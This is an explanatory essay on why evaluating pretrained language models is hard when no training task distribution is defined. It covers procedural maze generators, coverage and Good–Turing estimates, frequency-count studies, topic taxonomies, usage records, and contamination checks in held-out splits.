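# Evaluating pretrained models without a defined training task distribution

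## Training from a task generator and training on web text

Evaluating an AI model before release means judging, from a limited number of tests, how it will behave on the far larger number of requests that users will send it. Evaluators regularly ask three questions. How much of the range of inputs the model may receive do the tests cover? Were the test items kept out of the training data, so that a good score reflects ability rather than memory? When the model does something surprising, is the behaviour new, or does it repeat something from training?

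Each answer depends on how the tests compare with the training. Most machine learning theory simplifies this comparison by assuming that training and test data follow the same probability distribution, but *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption rarely holds outside controlled research settings. For models trained on web text, a problem arises before anyone can check whether the distributions match. The training data is a distribution over documents, but evaluators want to know about tasks, and nobody has specified how to derive a distribution over tasks from the one over documents.

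### Tasks from a program

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from rewards. An agent that practises on one fixed game level can memorise it, so researchers often write a task generator, a program with explicit rules that produces as many different tasks as they want. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games whose levels are generated this way. The program sets each level's layout, its graphics, and where and when objects appear, all determined by a single number called the seed.

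Training then runs as a loop. The program builds a level from a new seed, the agent plays it to the end, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent according to the reward. For the harder of two settings, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and testing on the full range the program can produce. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, extended this approach to three-dimensional worlds where the goals vary as well as the layout.

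A maze generator is simple enough to illustrate all the terms. For *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote one to test models that read images. It takes a grid size (5×5 to 20×20) and a wall density, the share of candidate cells that become walls (0 to 55 per cent). It puts the start and the goal on opposite edges, then adds walls one at a time, checking after each that a route remains (unless the user has asked for an unsolvable maze).

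A task consists of one such maze, the instruction to find the shortest route, and the rule for marking the answer. To define a task distribution, somebody must also specify how often each setting comes up. Suppose the program picks the side length uniformly from the sixteen whole numbers between 5 and 20, and the density uniformly between 0 and 55 per cent. Then a 20×20 maze turns up once in 16 draws on average, and a 20×20 maze with a density setting above 50 per cent about once in 176.

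The support of the distribution is the set of mazes that the program can produce, however rarely. A 25×25 maze lies outside it, and so does a maze whose start and goal sit side by side in the middle of the grid. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers several generating algorithms. One of them, randomised depth-first search, by default carves passages so that exactly one route joins any two cells. If the program uses this default, every maze with a loop is outside the support, whatever its size. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) creates test mazes that the training program could never have made by taking a loop-free maze and opening extra passages, each of which creates a loop.

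The program generates each maze with fresh random numbers and the same rules, so the mazes are independent and identically distributed. Training on 9,000 of 10,000 mazes and keeping back the other 1,000 gives a held-out split. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) formally defines such a split as two sets of tasks with no member in common, both sampled from one distribution. Because the 1,000 mazes come from the same distribution as any other maze the program might produce, the agent's average score on them estimates its average over the whole distribution, and the likely error follows from the sample size. If the agent solves 90 per cent of them, the standard error is just under one percentage point.

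Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put this into general notation. The context c is whatever the program fixes before play begins, such as a seed or a list of settings. C is the set of all contexts and p(c) the probability of drawing each. Training uses a subset C_train and testing a subset C_test. If R(π, C′) stands for the average reward that an agent with behaviour π earns over the contexts in C′, then

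generalisation gap = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

A small gap between training and test scores doesn't prove ability, since an agent that acts at random scores equally badly on both. In the easier setting of Procgen, p is uniform over 200 seeds during training and over all seeds at test time. The test range includes the training seeds, but this matters little when the supply of levels is nearly endless.

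Contamination is the presence of test items, or equivalents of them, in the training data. An evaluator who has the task generator can look for both. The maze library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues has one filter for exact copies and another for mazes that differ in only a few places. A check for exact copies would miss a mirrored or rotated one, but a square grid has only eight orientations, so a program can try them all.

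Coverage and novelty also become computable. Coverage is the share of a reference distribution (the distribution a test set is measured against) that lies close to at least one test, for some stated measure of closeness. If two mazes count as close when they have the same side length, a test set that includes every size up to 13×13 and nothing larger covers nine of the sixteen sizes, or 56 per cent. Novelty is a test's distance from the nearest training example. For mazes of one size, it could be the smallest number of wall changes needed to turn a new maze into a training maze.

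### Documents from a crawl

In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. Training minimises −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) over all positions i. This objective is the same for all kinds of text, including recipes, court judgments and pages of puzzles.

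*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. Automatic classifiers then sorted the pages into 480 groups, with 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality within each topic. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, scored them on a suite of benchmark tasks, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. The highest-quality pages could appear up to seven times. With academic papers, code and some smaller sources added, the final mixture had about 6 trillion tokens.

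So the distribution over documents can be precise, down to the weight of each group. The weights were also based partly on tasks. But group labels such as "Politics" or "Science and Technology" describe what a page is about and don't specify what a model could learn to do from it.

Olmo 3 is trained on explicit tasks after the main pretraining stage. It first goes through "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens, many of them synthetic. For example, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Post-training then uses worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that relies partly on problems whose answers a program can check. An evaluator could list all these tasks but would learn little from the list about what the model had already learned from the web. Ettinger and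 colleagues kept structured task data out of the main pretraining stage because they considered it too scarce to matter at that scale and worried that its outsized effect on benchmark scores would confuse their comparisons of other sources.

A language model's training text can come from a task generator, just as a game-playing agent's training tasks do. For example, the library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues can write a maze as a line of text that gives the open connections between cells, then the start and the goal, then the route. Every definition above would apply unchanged to a language model trained only on such lines.

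If a model's training mazes come from a generator, one can easily calculate how often it was trained on 12×12 mazes with 40 per cent walls. For a web crawl, it is not clear what one would count. The crawl might contain a puzzle page with mazes drawn in keyboard characters, a programming tutorial on shortest paths, a travel article about hedge mazes and the source code of a maze generator.

### Secret, unsearchable and task-undefined data

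The complaint that nobody knows what a language model learned from runs together problems with quite different remedies.

Many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without revealing the pretraining data. Outsiders then depend on what the developer chooses to report. For example, according to a footnote in *OLMo* (2024), the developers of Llama 2 reported that its pretraining data contained test questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

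Open-data models, whose developers publish the training data in a form that others can search, remove this obstacle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses the term "fully open approach" for releasing weights, training data, training code and recipes together. It lists Pythia, Amber, DCLM, MAP Neo, SmolLM and the first OLMo as examples, and Ettinger and colleagues add Marin and Apertus. The first OLMo also came with tools for inspecting which data the model was trained on at each step.

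A public corpus can still be too large to inspect. The pretraining mixture of Olmo 3 contains 3.87 billion documents, and reading one every second without a break would take more than 120 years. Software can search for an exact phrase, given a suitable index. Semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach what a test item requires in different words, are harder to find. These are problems of cost and engineering, and they should ease as search tools improve.

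Suppose both obstacles are removed, so that the evaluator has every document, in the order the model saw them, and a search tool that never misses. The question about 12×12 mazes still has no answer, because no rule maps the documents to a set of tasks with probabilities. Of the three problems, only this one, which we can call task-undefined data, remains.

### Why documents are not tasks

Write P(d) for the probability of drawing document d during training. A distribution over tasks, Q(t), would follow if one also had a rule K(t | d) for how much of document d to credit to task t:

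Q(t) = Σ_d K(t | d) · P(d)

Disclosure provides P but not K, and there are several reasons to doubt that a single K exists.

A forum answer that explains how to get out of a hedge maze by keeping one hand on the wall could count as solving a maze, giving directions, explaining an algorithm or practising polite English. Each label is defensible, and each produces a different Q.

Models also learn from documents in combination. A model might learn to solve mazes from a page on graph search together with thousands of text grids that have nothing to do with mazes. How much the page and the grids each contribute probably depends on the model and the rest of its training data.

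A task also includes a standard of success. Rodríguez Salgado counts a maze as solved only if the model correctly states whether a route exists, gives the right length and produces a path that matches one of the listed shortest routes. Web text doesn't come with such a standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scoring rule as part of a language model's evaluation distribution, and the target distribution as open to change. On that view, even a complete list of the questions in a corpus would not be a task distribution, because someone would still have to decide how to mark the answers.

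One can object that web text also contains tasks, though only implicitly. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented GPT-2 as a step towards systems that learn tasks "from their naturally occurring demonstrations", partly because they thought it would be very difficult to keep scaling up the work of creating datasets and designing objectives. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes pretraining as having a "natural" broad distribution of tasks "implicitly contained in predicting the text itself", and mentions procedural generation as one way to obtain explicit tasks instead. The theoretical framework in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) also treats pretraining as unsupervised learning of many natural-language tasks at once.

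This may well be a good account of why language models work, but it helps an evaluator less, because a distribution that nobody can sample from or list cannot serve as the reference for a test. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that a model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in a prompt. To study this, they generated a small synthetic corpus instead of using messy web-scale data, so that they could specify its concepts. With real web text, the analyst would again have to decide how many hidden tasks there are and of what kind.

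Even researchers who have the full corpus must get their definition of a task from elsewhere. To find the training text relevant to a task, the method in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) starts with a separate dataset of inputs and correct outputs for that task, then uses matching phrases from the two to search the corpus. It therefore can't identify tasks for which nobody has compiled a dataset.

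*LMD3* (2024) does not use tasks. It counts any passage taken directly from the training corpus as in-distribution and everything else as out-of-distribution. This rule is easy to apply, but it tracks membership in a set of texts. If a puzzle page were in the corpus, its maze would be in-distribution, and the same maze with one wall moved would be out. With the maze generator, both would normally be ordinary draws from the same support.

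Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for heavily pretrained language models, so they start with a case where they can define it. They train a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. They expect these stories to contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word is almost by construction outside the model's training data.

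## Coverage estimates when the task space is undefined

The coverage of a set of maze tests is easy to calculate when closeness depends only on maze size, because the generator picks each size from a fixed list equally often. Evaluators would like a similar figure for language models, and the full definition of coverage shows what they would need to calculate it.

Let Q be the reference distribution, T the set of tests, and d(t, s) the distance between tasks t and s. The coverage of T is the probability that a task t drawn from Q lies within some distance r of at least one test:

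coverage(T) = Pr_{t∼Q} [ d(t, s) ≤ r for some s in T ]

The formula requires a task space for t to range over, a probability for each task in that space, and a distance measure with a radius r, the largest distance that counts as near.

Each input can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the distance is the difference in side length. With r = 0, tests of every size up to 13×13 cover nine of the sixteen sizes, as before. With r = 1, which assumes that a result at one size also holds for the next size up or down, the same tests also cover 14×14. Testing only five sizes (6, 9, 12, 15 and 18) would then cover fifteen of the sixteen (94 per cent). But if half of all mazes were 20×20, those five sizes would cover only 50 per cent of mazes. None of these figures reflects wall density, because the distance depends only on side length.

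For a pretrained model, the task space and the probabilities are both missing, even when the corpus is public.

A distance is easier to obtain. A common method is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used embeddings to compare model outputs with the entire public corpus of the SmolLM models.

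The distance between two texts may be a poor measure of the distance between the tasks they describe. "What is 23 times 18?" and "What is 23 plus 18?" differ by one word but require different skills, while a long story about buying 23 boxes of 18 eggs requires the same multiplication as the first question. With a maze generator, an evaluator can draw many pairs of mazes a set distance apart and check whether success on one predicts success on the other. For a language model, the same check works only on tasks that somebody has thought to write down.

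### Two calculations that need random draws

Two standard statistical results look like a way round the problem, because neither needs a distance.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 tasks independently from Q and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate were p, a clean run would have probability (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A model that fails more than 0.3 per cent of the time would pass all 1,000 tasks less than one time in twenty, so an evaluator who sees no failures can put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For n draws without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. The draws must be independent. If the 1,000 tasks are 100 questions in ten wordings each, they may give little more information than 100 independent draws, for which the limit is about 3 per cent.

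The other result, the Good–Turing estimate, approximates how much of Q the sample has missed. It was developed for counting species, and it requires the evaluator to sort the draws into categories. If n₁ categories appear exactly once in n draws, the probability that the next draw belongs to an unseen category is about n₁/n. With 30 such categories in 1,000 draws, that probability is about 3 per cent.

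This works because a new draw is in almost the same position relative to the sample as a draw removed from it at random. The removed draw's category is absent from the remaining draws only if that category occurred exactly once in the full sample, which has probability n₁/n.

The 3 per cent is a share of future draws, and it could be spread over ten categories or ten thousand. The figure also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the draws into categories. After 1,000 draws from the maze generator, all sixteen sizes will almost certainly have appeared many times, so the unseen mass by size is zero. If every distinct maze counts as its own category, nearly all the draws will be unique and the unseen mass will be close to 100 per cent.

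Both calculations apply only to the distribution the samples came from. Benchmark developers rarely draw tasks at random. They choose subjects, collect or write questions, and discard those that seem too easy or ambiguous. An evaluator can still sample 1,000 questions from a large benchmark and apply the zero-failure limit, but the result bounds the failure rate only for that benchmark.

The Good–Turing estimate does worse, because it can simply reflect how the authors chose the tasks. If they plan 50 questions on each of twenty subjects, no subject appears only once, so the estimated unseen mass is zero. If they require all 1,000 tasks to be different, the estimate is 100 per cent.

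Published coverage figures often measure coverage of a list of tasks that a benchmark's creators chose. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has 57 subtasks. *EffiEval* (2025) reports that the 100-question subsets two earlier methods select from MMLU include only 46 and 37 of these subtasks, while a method that adds questions until a measure of capability coverage reaches 80 per cent includes all 57. This is useful to anyone who wants a shorter version of MMLU, but it doesn't show how much of a wider task space the 57 subtasks cover.

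Adding more subjects to the list doesn't solve the problem, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues. The paper says that a finite set of tests can support limited generalisations if the evaluator can defend how the items were generated and the assumptions about sampling. It then applies the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits several hypotheses that agree on everything observed so far and disagree elsewhere. Passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis that a model is generally capable, but it also fits the hypothesis that the model is capable only in those four fields, on questions of that style. Testing a fifth field would rule out some narrow hypotheses but leave many others, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that results extend beyond the tested fields.

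Benchmark authors could reply that their choices are informative, since people write tests for things they consider important. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) relies on this idea. Its method selects pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark questions, and one variant targets many benchmarks at once, on the grounds that benchmarks capture human judgements about useful tasks. Benchmarks do seem to be a fair rough guide to what people value.

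Selecting documents this way makes the benchmark a worse guide to the training data, however, because it skews the training data towards the test. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) reports that scores can improve on tasks that match the benchmarks while generalisation gets worse outside the region where the training data is concentrated.

### Counting the ingredients of a task

Evaluators who cannot count how often a task appeared in the training data may still be able to count occurrences of its components, such as the numbers in a sum or the names in a question. They can then use the frequency of those components as a proxy for the task's unknown probability.

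Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, its public training corpus. They then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and compared its accuracy on the most and least frequent tenths of the first numbers:

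performance gap = accuracy (top 10% by frequency) − accuracy (bottom 10%)

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 per cent of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. For addition, it got 88 per cent right and the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. GPT-J is weak by present standards, and current systems may not have gaps of this size.

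Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the numbers people write most often probably include 10, 20 and 50, which are also easy to multiply by. The researchers also found no gap on one task, converting decades to years. Given eight examples, GPT-J did this almost perfectly whatever the number, perhaps because adding a zero is a rule a model can learn once and apply each time. They note that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task.

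Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) come closer to establishing a cause in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25 per cent to above 55 per cent as the number of such documents increased from 10 to 10,000.

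They then trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once on the same corpus without the documents that matched a sample of the questions, which made up about 30 per cent of the text. Deleting these documents sharply reduced accuracy on the questions that had many matches in the full corpus. On a second dataset, human accuracy was highest for the questions with the fewest matches, so the rarer questions weren't simply harder.

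The matching is rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 matched documents by hand and found that 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. They also discarded every question with no matching document, because they thought that most zero counts came from errors in recognising names. This is reasonable for their purpose but awkward for estimating coverage, because an evaluator would most like to find the questions that have no support in the corpus.

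Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same questions across five public corpora and found rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A public corpus might therefore give a fair idea of which facts are rare in an undisclosed one, if the undisclosed corpus also comes mostly from the web. They tried this for GPT-3 by scaling up the counts from a smaller collection of web pages, and put the results in an appendix because of the added uncertainty.

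The same approach works for images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that recognise or generate pictures. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time its frequency grew by a constant factor. The trend remained in a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. They checked this because common concepts might also have more near copies of the test images in the training data.

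They also used the counts to build a test set of rare concepts, "Let It Wag!", and models did markedly worse on it. This seems the most practical use of frequency counts for evaluators, because a test set of only common material will overstate a model's ability, and counting can reveal this before anyone runs the test.

Udandarao and colleagues drew their list of 4,029 concepts from 27 existing test sets. They took the class names from the classification tests and the nouns from captions and prompts, then dropped concepts that appeared in fewer than five test examples. So they could say how common each tested concept is in training, but not what share of the training concepts the tests include. The arithmetic and trivia studies have the same limit, because their researchers also used the tests to decide what to count.

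Names, numbers and objects are also unusually easy to look up. Skills have no such obvious ingredients, and Razeghi and colleagues expected that choosing suitable terms for commonsense reasoning would be difficult. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* tries to go further with its matching phrases from inputs and outputs, which it pairs by the similarity of their embeddings and calls task-grams. For translation, a task-gram might be an English phrase and its French equivalent. Counting documents that contain both phrases gives an estimate of how strongly the corpus links them:

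P(output phrase | input phrase) = documents with both / documents with the input phrase

If a model's probabilities for the output phrases correlate with these estimates, its behaviour tracks the statistics of its training text. For trivia questions, the rank correlation was above 0.35 at the best-fitting phrase length. Translation and school mathematics showed no significant correlation, although performance on both tended to improve when the corpus contained more relevant pairs. Related text plausibly helps a model acquire these skills without determining what it writes. If so, counts would be a reasonable proxy for exposure to facts but a much weaker one for exposure to skills.

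*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tests a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model during its first 1,000 training steps on comparisons such as which of two countries is larger. In this period, the frequency of the names in the training data was the dominant influence on the model's answers. The paper treats this as a phase of learning, which suggests that the effect of a name's frequency depends on how far training has gone, so an evaluator can't infer ability from frequency alone.

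Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that failures on infrequent, specialised and cultural knowledge persist despite scaling, and that researchers have not characterised them well. *CoLoTa* (2025) notes that earlier studies of rare entities tested factual recall, and instead tests commonsense reasoning about such entities. This extends the range of tests, but people still had to choose the entities and write the questions.

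### Sorting the web by topic and format

An alternative is to take the categories from the corpus, so they don't depend on any test. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) divided web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or discussion forums. They drafted the categories from existing web directories, refined them by having a large language model label sample pages, and trained small classifiers to imitate the model's labels. They applied the classifiers to a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

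An evaluator could label tests in the same way. The two sets of labels combine into 576 cells, and coverage would be the total share of tokens in cells that contain at least one test. Unlike most coverage figures, this one would have a denominator that the benchmark's designers didn't choose.

Some evidence suggests that the cells matter for what models learn. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two benchmarks. A larger model trained on the predicted mixture of topics and formats averaged 54.6 per cent over nine benchmarks, against 51.6 per cent for a model trained on the original proportions. Science and technology text suited MMLU, one of the two target benchmarks, while tutorials and pages on home and hobbies suited the other, HellaSwag, which tests commonsense about everyday situations.

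The cells are still groups of documents, and they are very coarse. Mathematics falls under science and technology, and recipes count as tutorials. A single question about long division could therefore "cover" a cell that also contains laptop repair guides, and 576 easy questions, one per cell, would achieve 100 per cent coverage.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much the cells leave out. They took two popular filters that pick out high-quality web pages, worked out what mixture of topics and formats each one produces, and trained models on random pages in the same proportions. This recovered 84 per cent of the filter's average improvement in benchmark scores for one filter, but only 35 per cent for the other, so most of the second filter's benefit came from differences between pages in the same cell.

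The choice of categories is partly a matter of convenience. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model couldn't reliably tell them apart. When an algorithm grouped the pages by their embeddings, the groups largely matched topics rather than formats. Grouping by website would give yet another set of categories, since about 18,500 sites in their corpus had more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million had fewer. A modest random sample of pages would cover the topics almost completely but miss millions of websites. They acknowledge that there are many valid taxonomies and that theirs is no definite "ground truth".

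The categories can also come from inside the model. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each concept c and benchmark b it computes

χ(b, c) = total activation of c on the items of b / average of this total over all concepts

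and then averages over a suite of benchmarks. A concept with an average below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent of the typical level, counts as missing from the suite.

This method can find omissions that no benchmark author thought of. But it treats all concepts equally, regardless of how often users need them, so it produces a list without probabilities. If a model never learned a concept, it may also have no feature for it, and the method then wouldn't detect the omission. A feature can also be active on a question that doesn't test the related skill.

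### Estimating what a model has not yet produced

The Good–Turing estimate needs random draws, which a language model can supply because its answers to a repeated question vary. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) use this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. They then merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem appeared.

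The number of new theorems that further questions would bring up is a different quantity from the unseen mass. Let n₁ be the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. The classical estimate of how many new theorems would appear in a second batch of answers as large as the first is n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … If 30 theorems appeared once, 10 twice, 4 three times and none more often, the second batch should contain about 24 new ones.

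For t further batches, the terms become t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …, and the estimate soon becomes unreliable as t grows. At t = 100, the value that Li and colleagues use, the first three multipliers are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so a tiny fluctuation in the counts would dominate the estimate. They therefore use a smoothed version, which shrinks the later terms and drops all those beyond a cut-off of 6, 8 or 10.

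The estimates changed some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 produced 868 different theorems and ChatGPT-4o produced 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. A larger share of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared only once or twice, which suggests that it had more theorems it hadn't yet produced.

Li and colleagues' statistics are well founded because, unlike the items in a hand-made benchmark, their samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the model's output for one prompt at one setting of randomness. They found that clearer instructions and more random sampling raised both the observed and the estimated number of theorems. Their estimated total was 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable system. The small model is unlikely to know six times as many theorems. Claude probably kept repeating the same famous ones, and the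 method measured the variety of its answers.

Li and colleagues also forecast far beyond the range they tested. They hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained, and their predictions were close. These checks went up to three times the size of the observed sample, while the headline estimates go up to 100 times.

The method can estimate coverage only for items that someone can list, verify and tell apart, such as theorem names and diseases. Li and colleagues point out that proof techniques mostly don't meet this requirement, and that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding the theorem.

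Another experiment uses a model's answers to 340 biomedical questions to estimate how many more medical subject terms its answers would cover if the questions continued. ChatGPT-4o's answers covered 2,351 terms, and the estimated total is nearly 20,000. But the test is still hand-chosen. Experts wrote the 340 questions, so the estimate applies to further questions of the kind those experts would write.

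### Records of use and lists of jobs

A company that runs a model as a service can also draw random samples from the requests people send. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with its models by subject, and the company's Economic Index matches conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark instead starts with occupations and bases its tests on the work people do in them.

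When the task space is undefined, coverage estimates replace the training distribution with a deployment distribution, D, the distribution of tasks that a model is given in use. Coverage under D is the share of use that resembles at least one test. If an evaluator samples 1,000 requests at random from the records of a given period and finds no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for that period was below about 0.3 per cent. Real requests don't come with an answer key, so this requires somebody who can judge whether each answer was a failure.

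Usage records are also biased. People stop asking for things a model does badly, so its weaknesses gradually disappear from the records. Outside evaluators usually can't sample from these records.

A list of occupational tasks avoids both problems but doesn't assign probabilities to the tasks. D would differ depending on whether tasks were weighted equally, by the hours people spend on them, or by wages. The list also omits what people do outside work, such as asking about a rash or a quarrel with a friend.

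Even a perfect record of use would not answer the original question. Suppose a fifth of all requests ask the model to fix code, and the tests include plenty of these. The tests then cover use well, but the model may succeed because its training data contained thousands of similar repairs in the same programming languages, and an evaluator can't tell from the records whether it did. To predict how well the model will handle a company's private programming language, the evaluator needs to know how far the tests are from the training data, and D contains no information about that.

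For common requests, users seem to have no reason to care what was in a model's training data unless it helps predict how often the model will fail on requests like theirs. If the mix of requests stays the same and the model handles 1,000 of them without failing, its failure rate can be put below 0.3 per cent, whether it reasoned its way to the answers or memorised them.

The reply is much weaker for behaviour that is rare but severe. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and one in a million leads the model to delete files the user wanted to keep, or about ten a day. A test of 1,000 requests with no failures is compatible with up to 30,000 such failures a day, and lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about 3 million draws with no failures. Coverage doesn't help either, since a test set that omitted every dangerous request would lose only a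 millionth of its coverage.

Evaluators can deal with part of this by giving more weight to severe outcomes. If f(t) is the probability that the model fails on task t and h(t) is the harm that results, the quantity of interest is

expected harm = Σ_t D(t) · f(t) · h(t)

and it makes sense to test more heavily where h(t) is large. This works when people can tell in advance which requests are dangerous, as with requests to delete files. When the danger lies in an unexpected failure on a request that looks harmless, they need some idea of where f(t) is high. Knowledge of the training data would be valuable for this. The experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, for example, suggest looking at questions about things that the corpus rarely mentions. So the training distribution matters to users after all, as a guide to where to look.

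New uses cause a different difficulty, because D describes past requests. Suppose that next year 95 per cent of requests still follow D and 5 per cent are of new kinds. A limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate for the old kinds doesn't apply to the new ones, all of which could fail. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 0.3 + 5, or about 5.3 per cent.

Evaluators can check for gradual change by building a test from one period's requests and seeing whether it predicts failures in the next. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* lists stability on data from later periods as one kind of evidence that would support extending a result. This check only works once the later requests exist. When a developer first lets a model control a user's computer, there are no records of what people will ask it to do there.

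## Held-out splits when the training data has no clear boundary

A developer without records of how a model is used can still ask whether its ability extends beyond the examples it learned from. The usual test is a held-out split. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that machine learning depends on this one simple trick.

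### What a random split can show

Suppose an agent trains on 9,000 of 10,000 generated mazes. It solves 99 per cent of the training mazes but 60 per cent of the other 1,000. The generalisation gap is 39 percentage points, which means that much of the training score came from memorising particular mazes.

The 1,000 mazes support this conclusion because they are fresh draws from the same generator and had no influence on the agent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of n such draws is likely to stray:

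Pr(|test average − true average| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

For n = 1,000, the right-hand side falls to 5 per cent when ε is about 4.3 percentage points. This requires no assumption about how the agent works or what the mazes look like. If 100 agents, all fixed before the test, are tested on the same 1,000 mazes, the margin that holds for all of them at once is only about 6.4 points, which helps to explain why a single test set can rank many models. The guarantee doesn't cover mazes that the generator can't produce.

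OpenAI also made a split of this kind for a language model, GPT-3. It held out some of the training text, removed duplicates of it from the rest, and tracked the model's prediction error on both parts. The gap between the two errors grew very little with model size or training time, so the model wasn't just memorising its training text. But the split divided documents rather than tasks, so the result concerns only how well GPT-3 predicts web text.

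### Searching for overlap afterwards

Developers evaluate tasks with benchmarks written separately from the training data, then search the training data for overlap. Since the training and test items were not drawn from a common distribution, the difference between training and test scores does not estimate a generalisation gap.

Early checks looked for shared strings of words. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* recounts that GPT-2's developers searched for 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) that appeared in both the training data and the test sets. For GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and training the model again would have cost too much. The researchers therefore divided each benchmark after training. They flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with the pretraining data, or that appeared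 there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. They then compared the model's score on the unflagged items with its score on the full benchmark.

The check flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed when the researchers left those items out. Many matches were harmless. In three reading comprehension tests, the check flagged over 90 per cent of the items, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained only the source passage, without the questions and answers. The check flagged 45 per cent of a pronoun test called Winograd, but there 132 items were in the training data, although in a different format.

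The unflagged items are also not a random sample of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 300 are flagged because they were adapted from popular web pages. The model has memorised none of them, but the flagged questions are easier, so it gets 90 per cent of them right and 75 per cent of the others. It therefore scores 79.5 per cent overall and 75 per cent on the unflagged questions, a drop that looks just like the effect of contamination.

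Something like this may have happened with PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the flagged items were easier but couldn't prove it, and marked the result with an asterisk. A random split avoids this problem because chance alone decides which half each item goes into.

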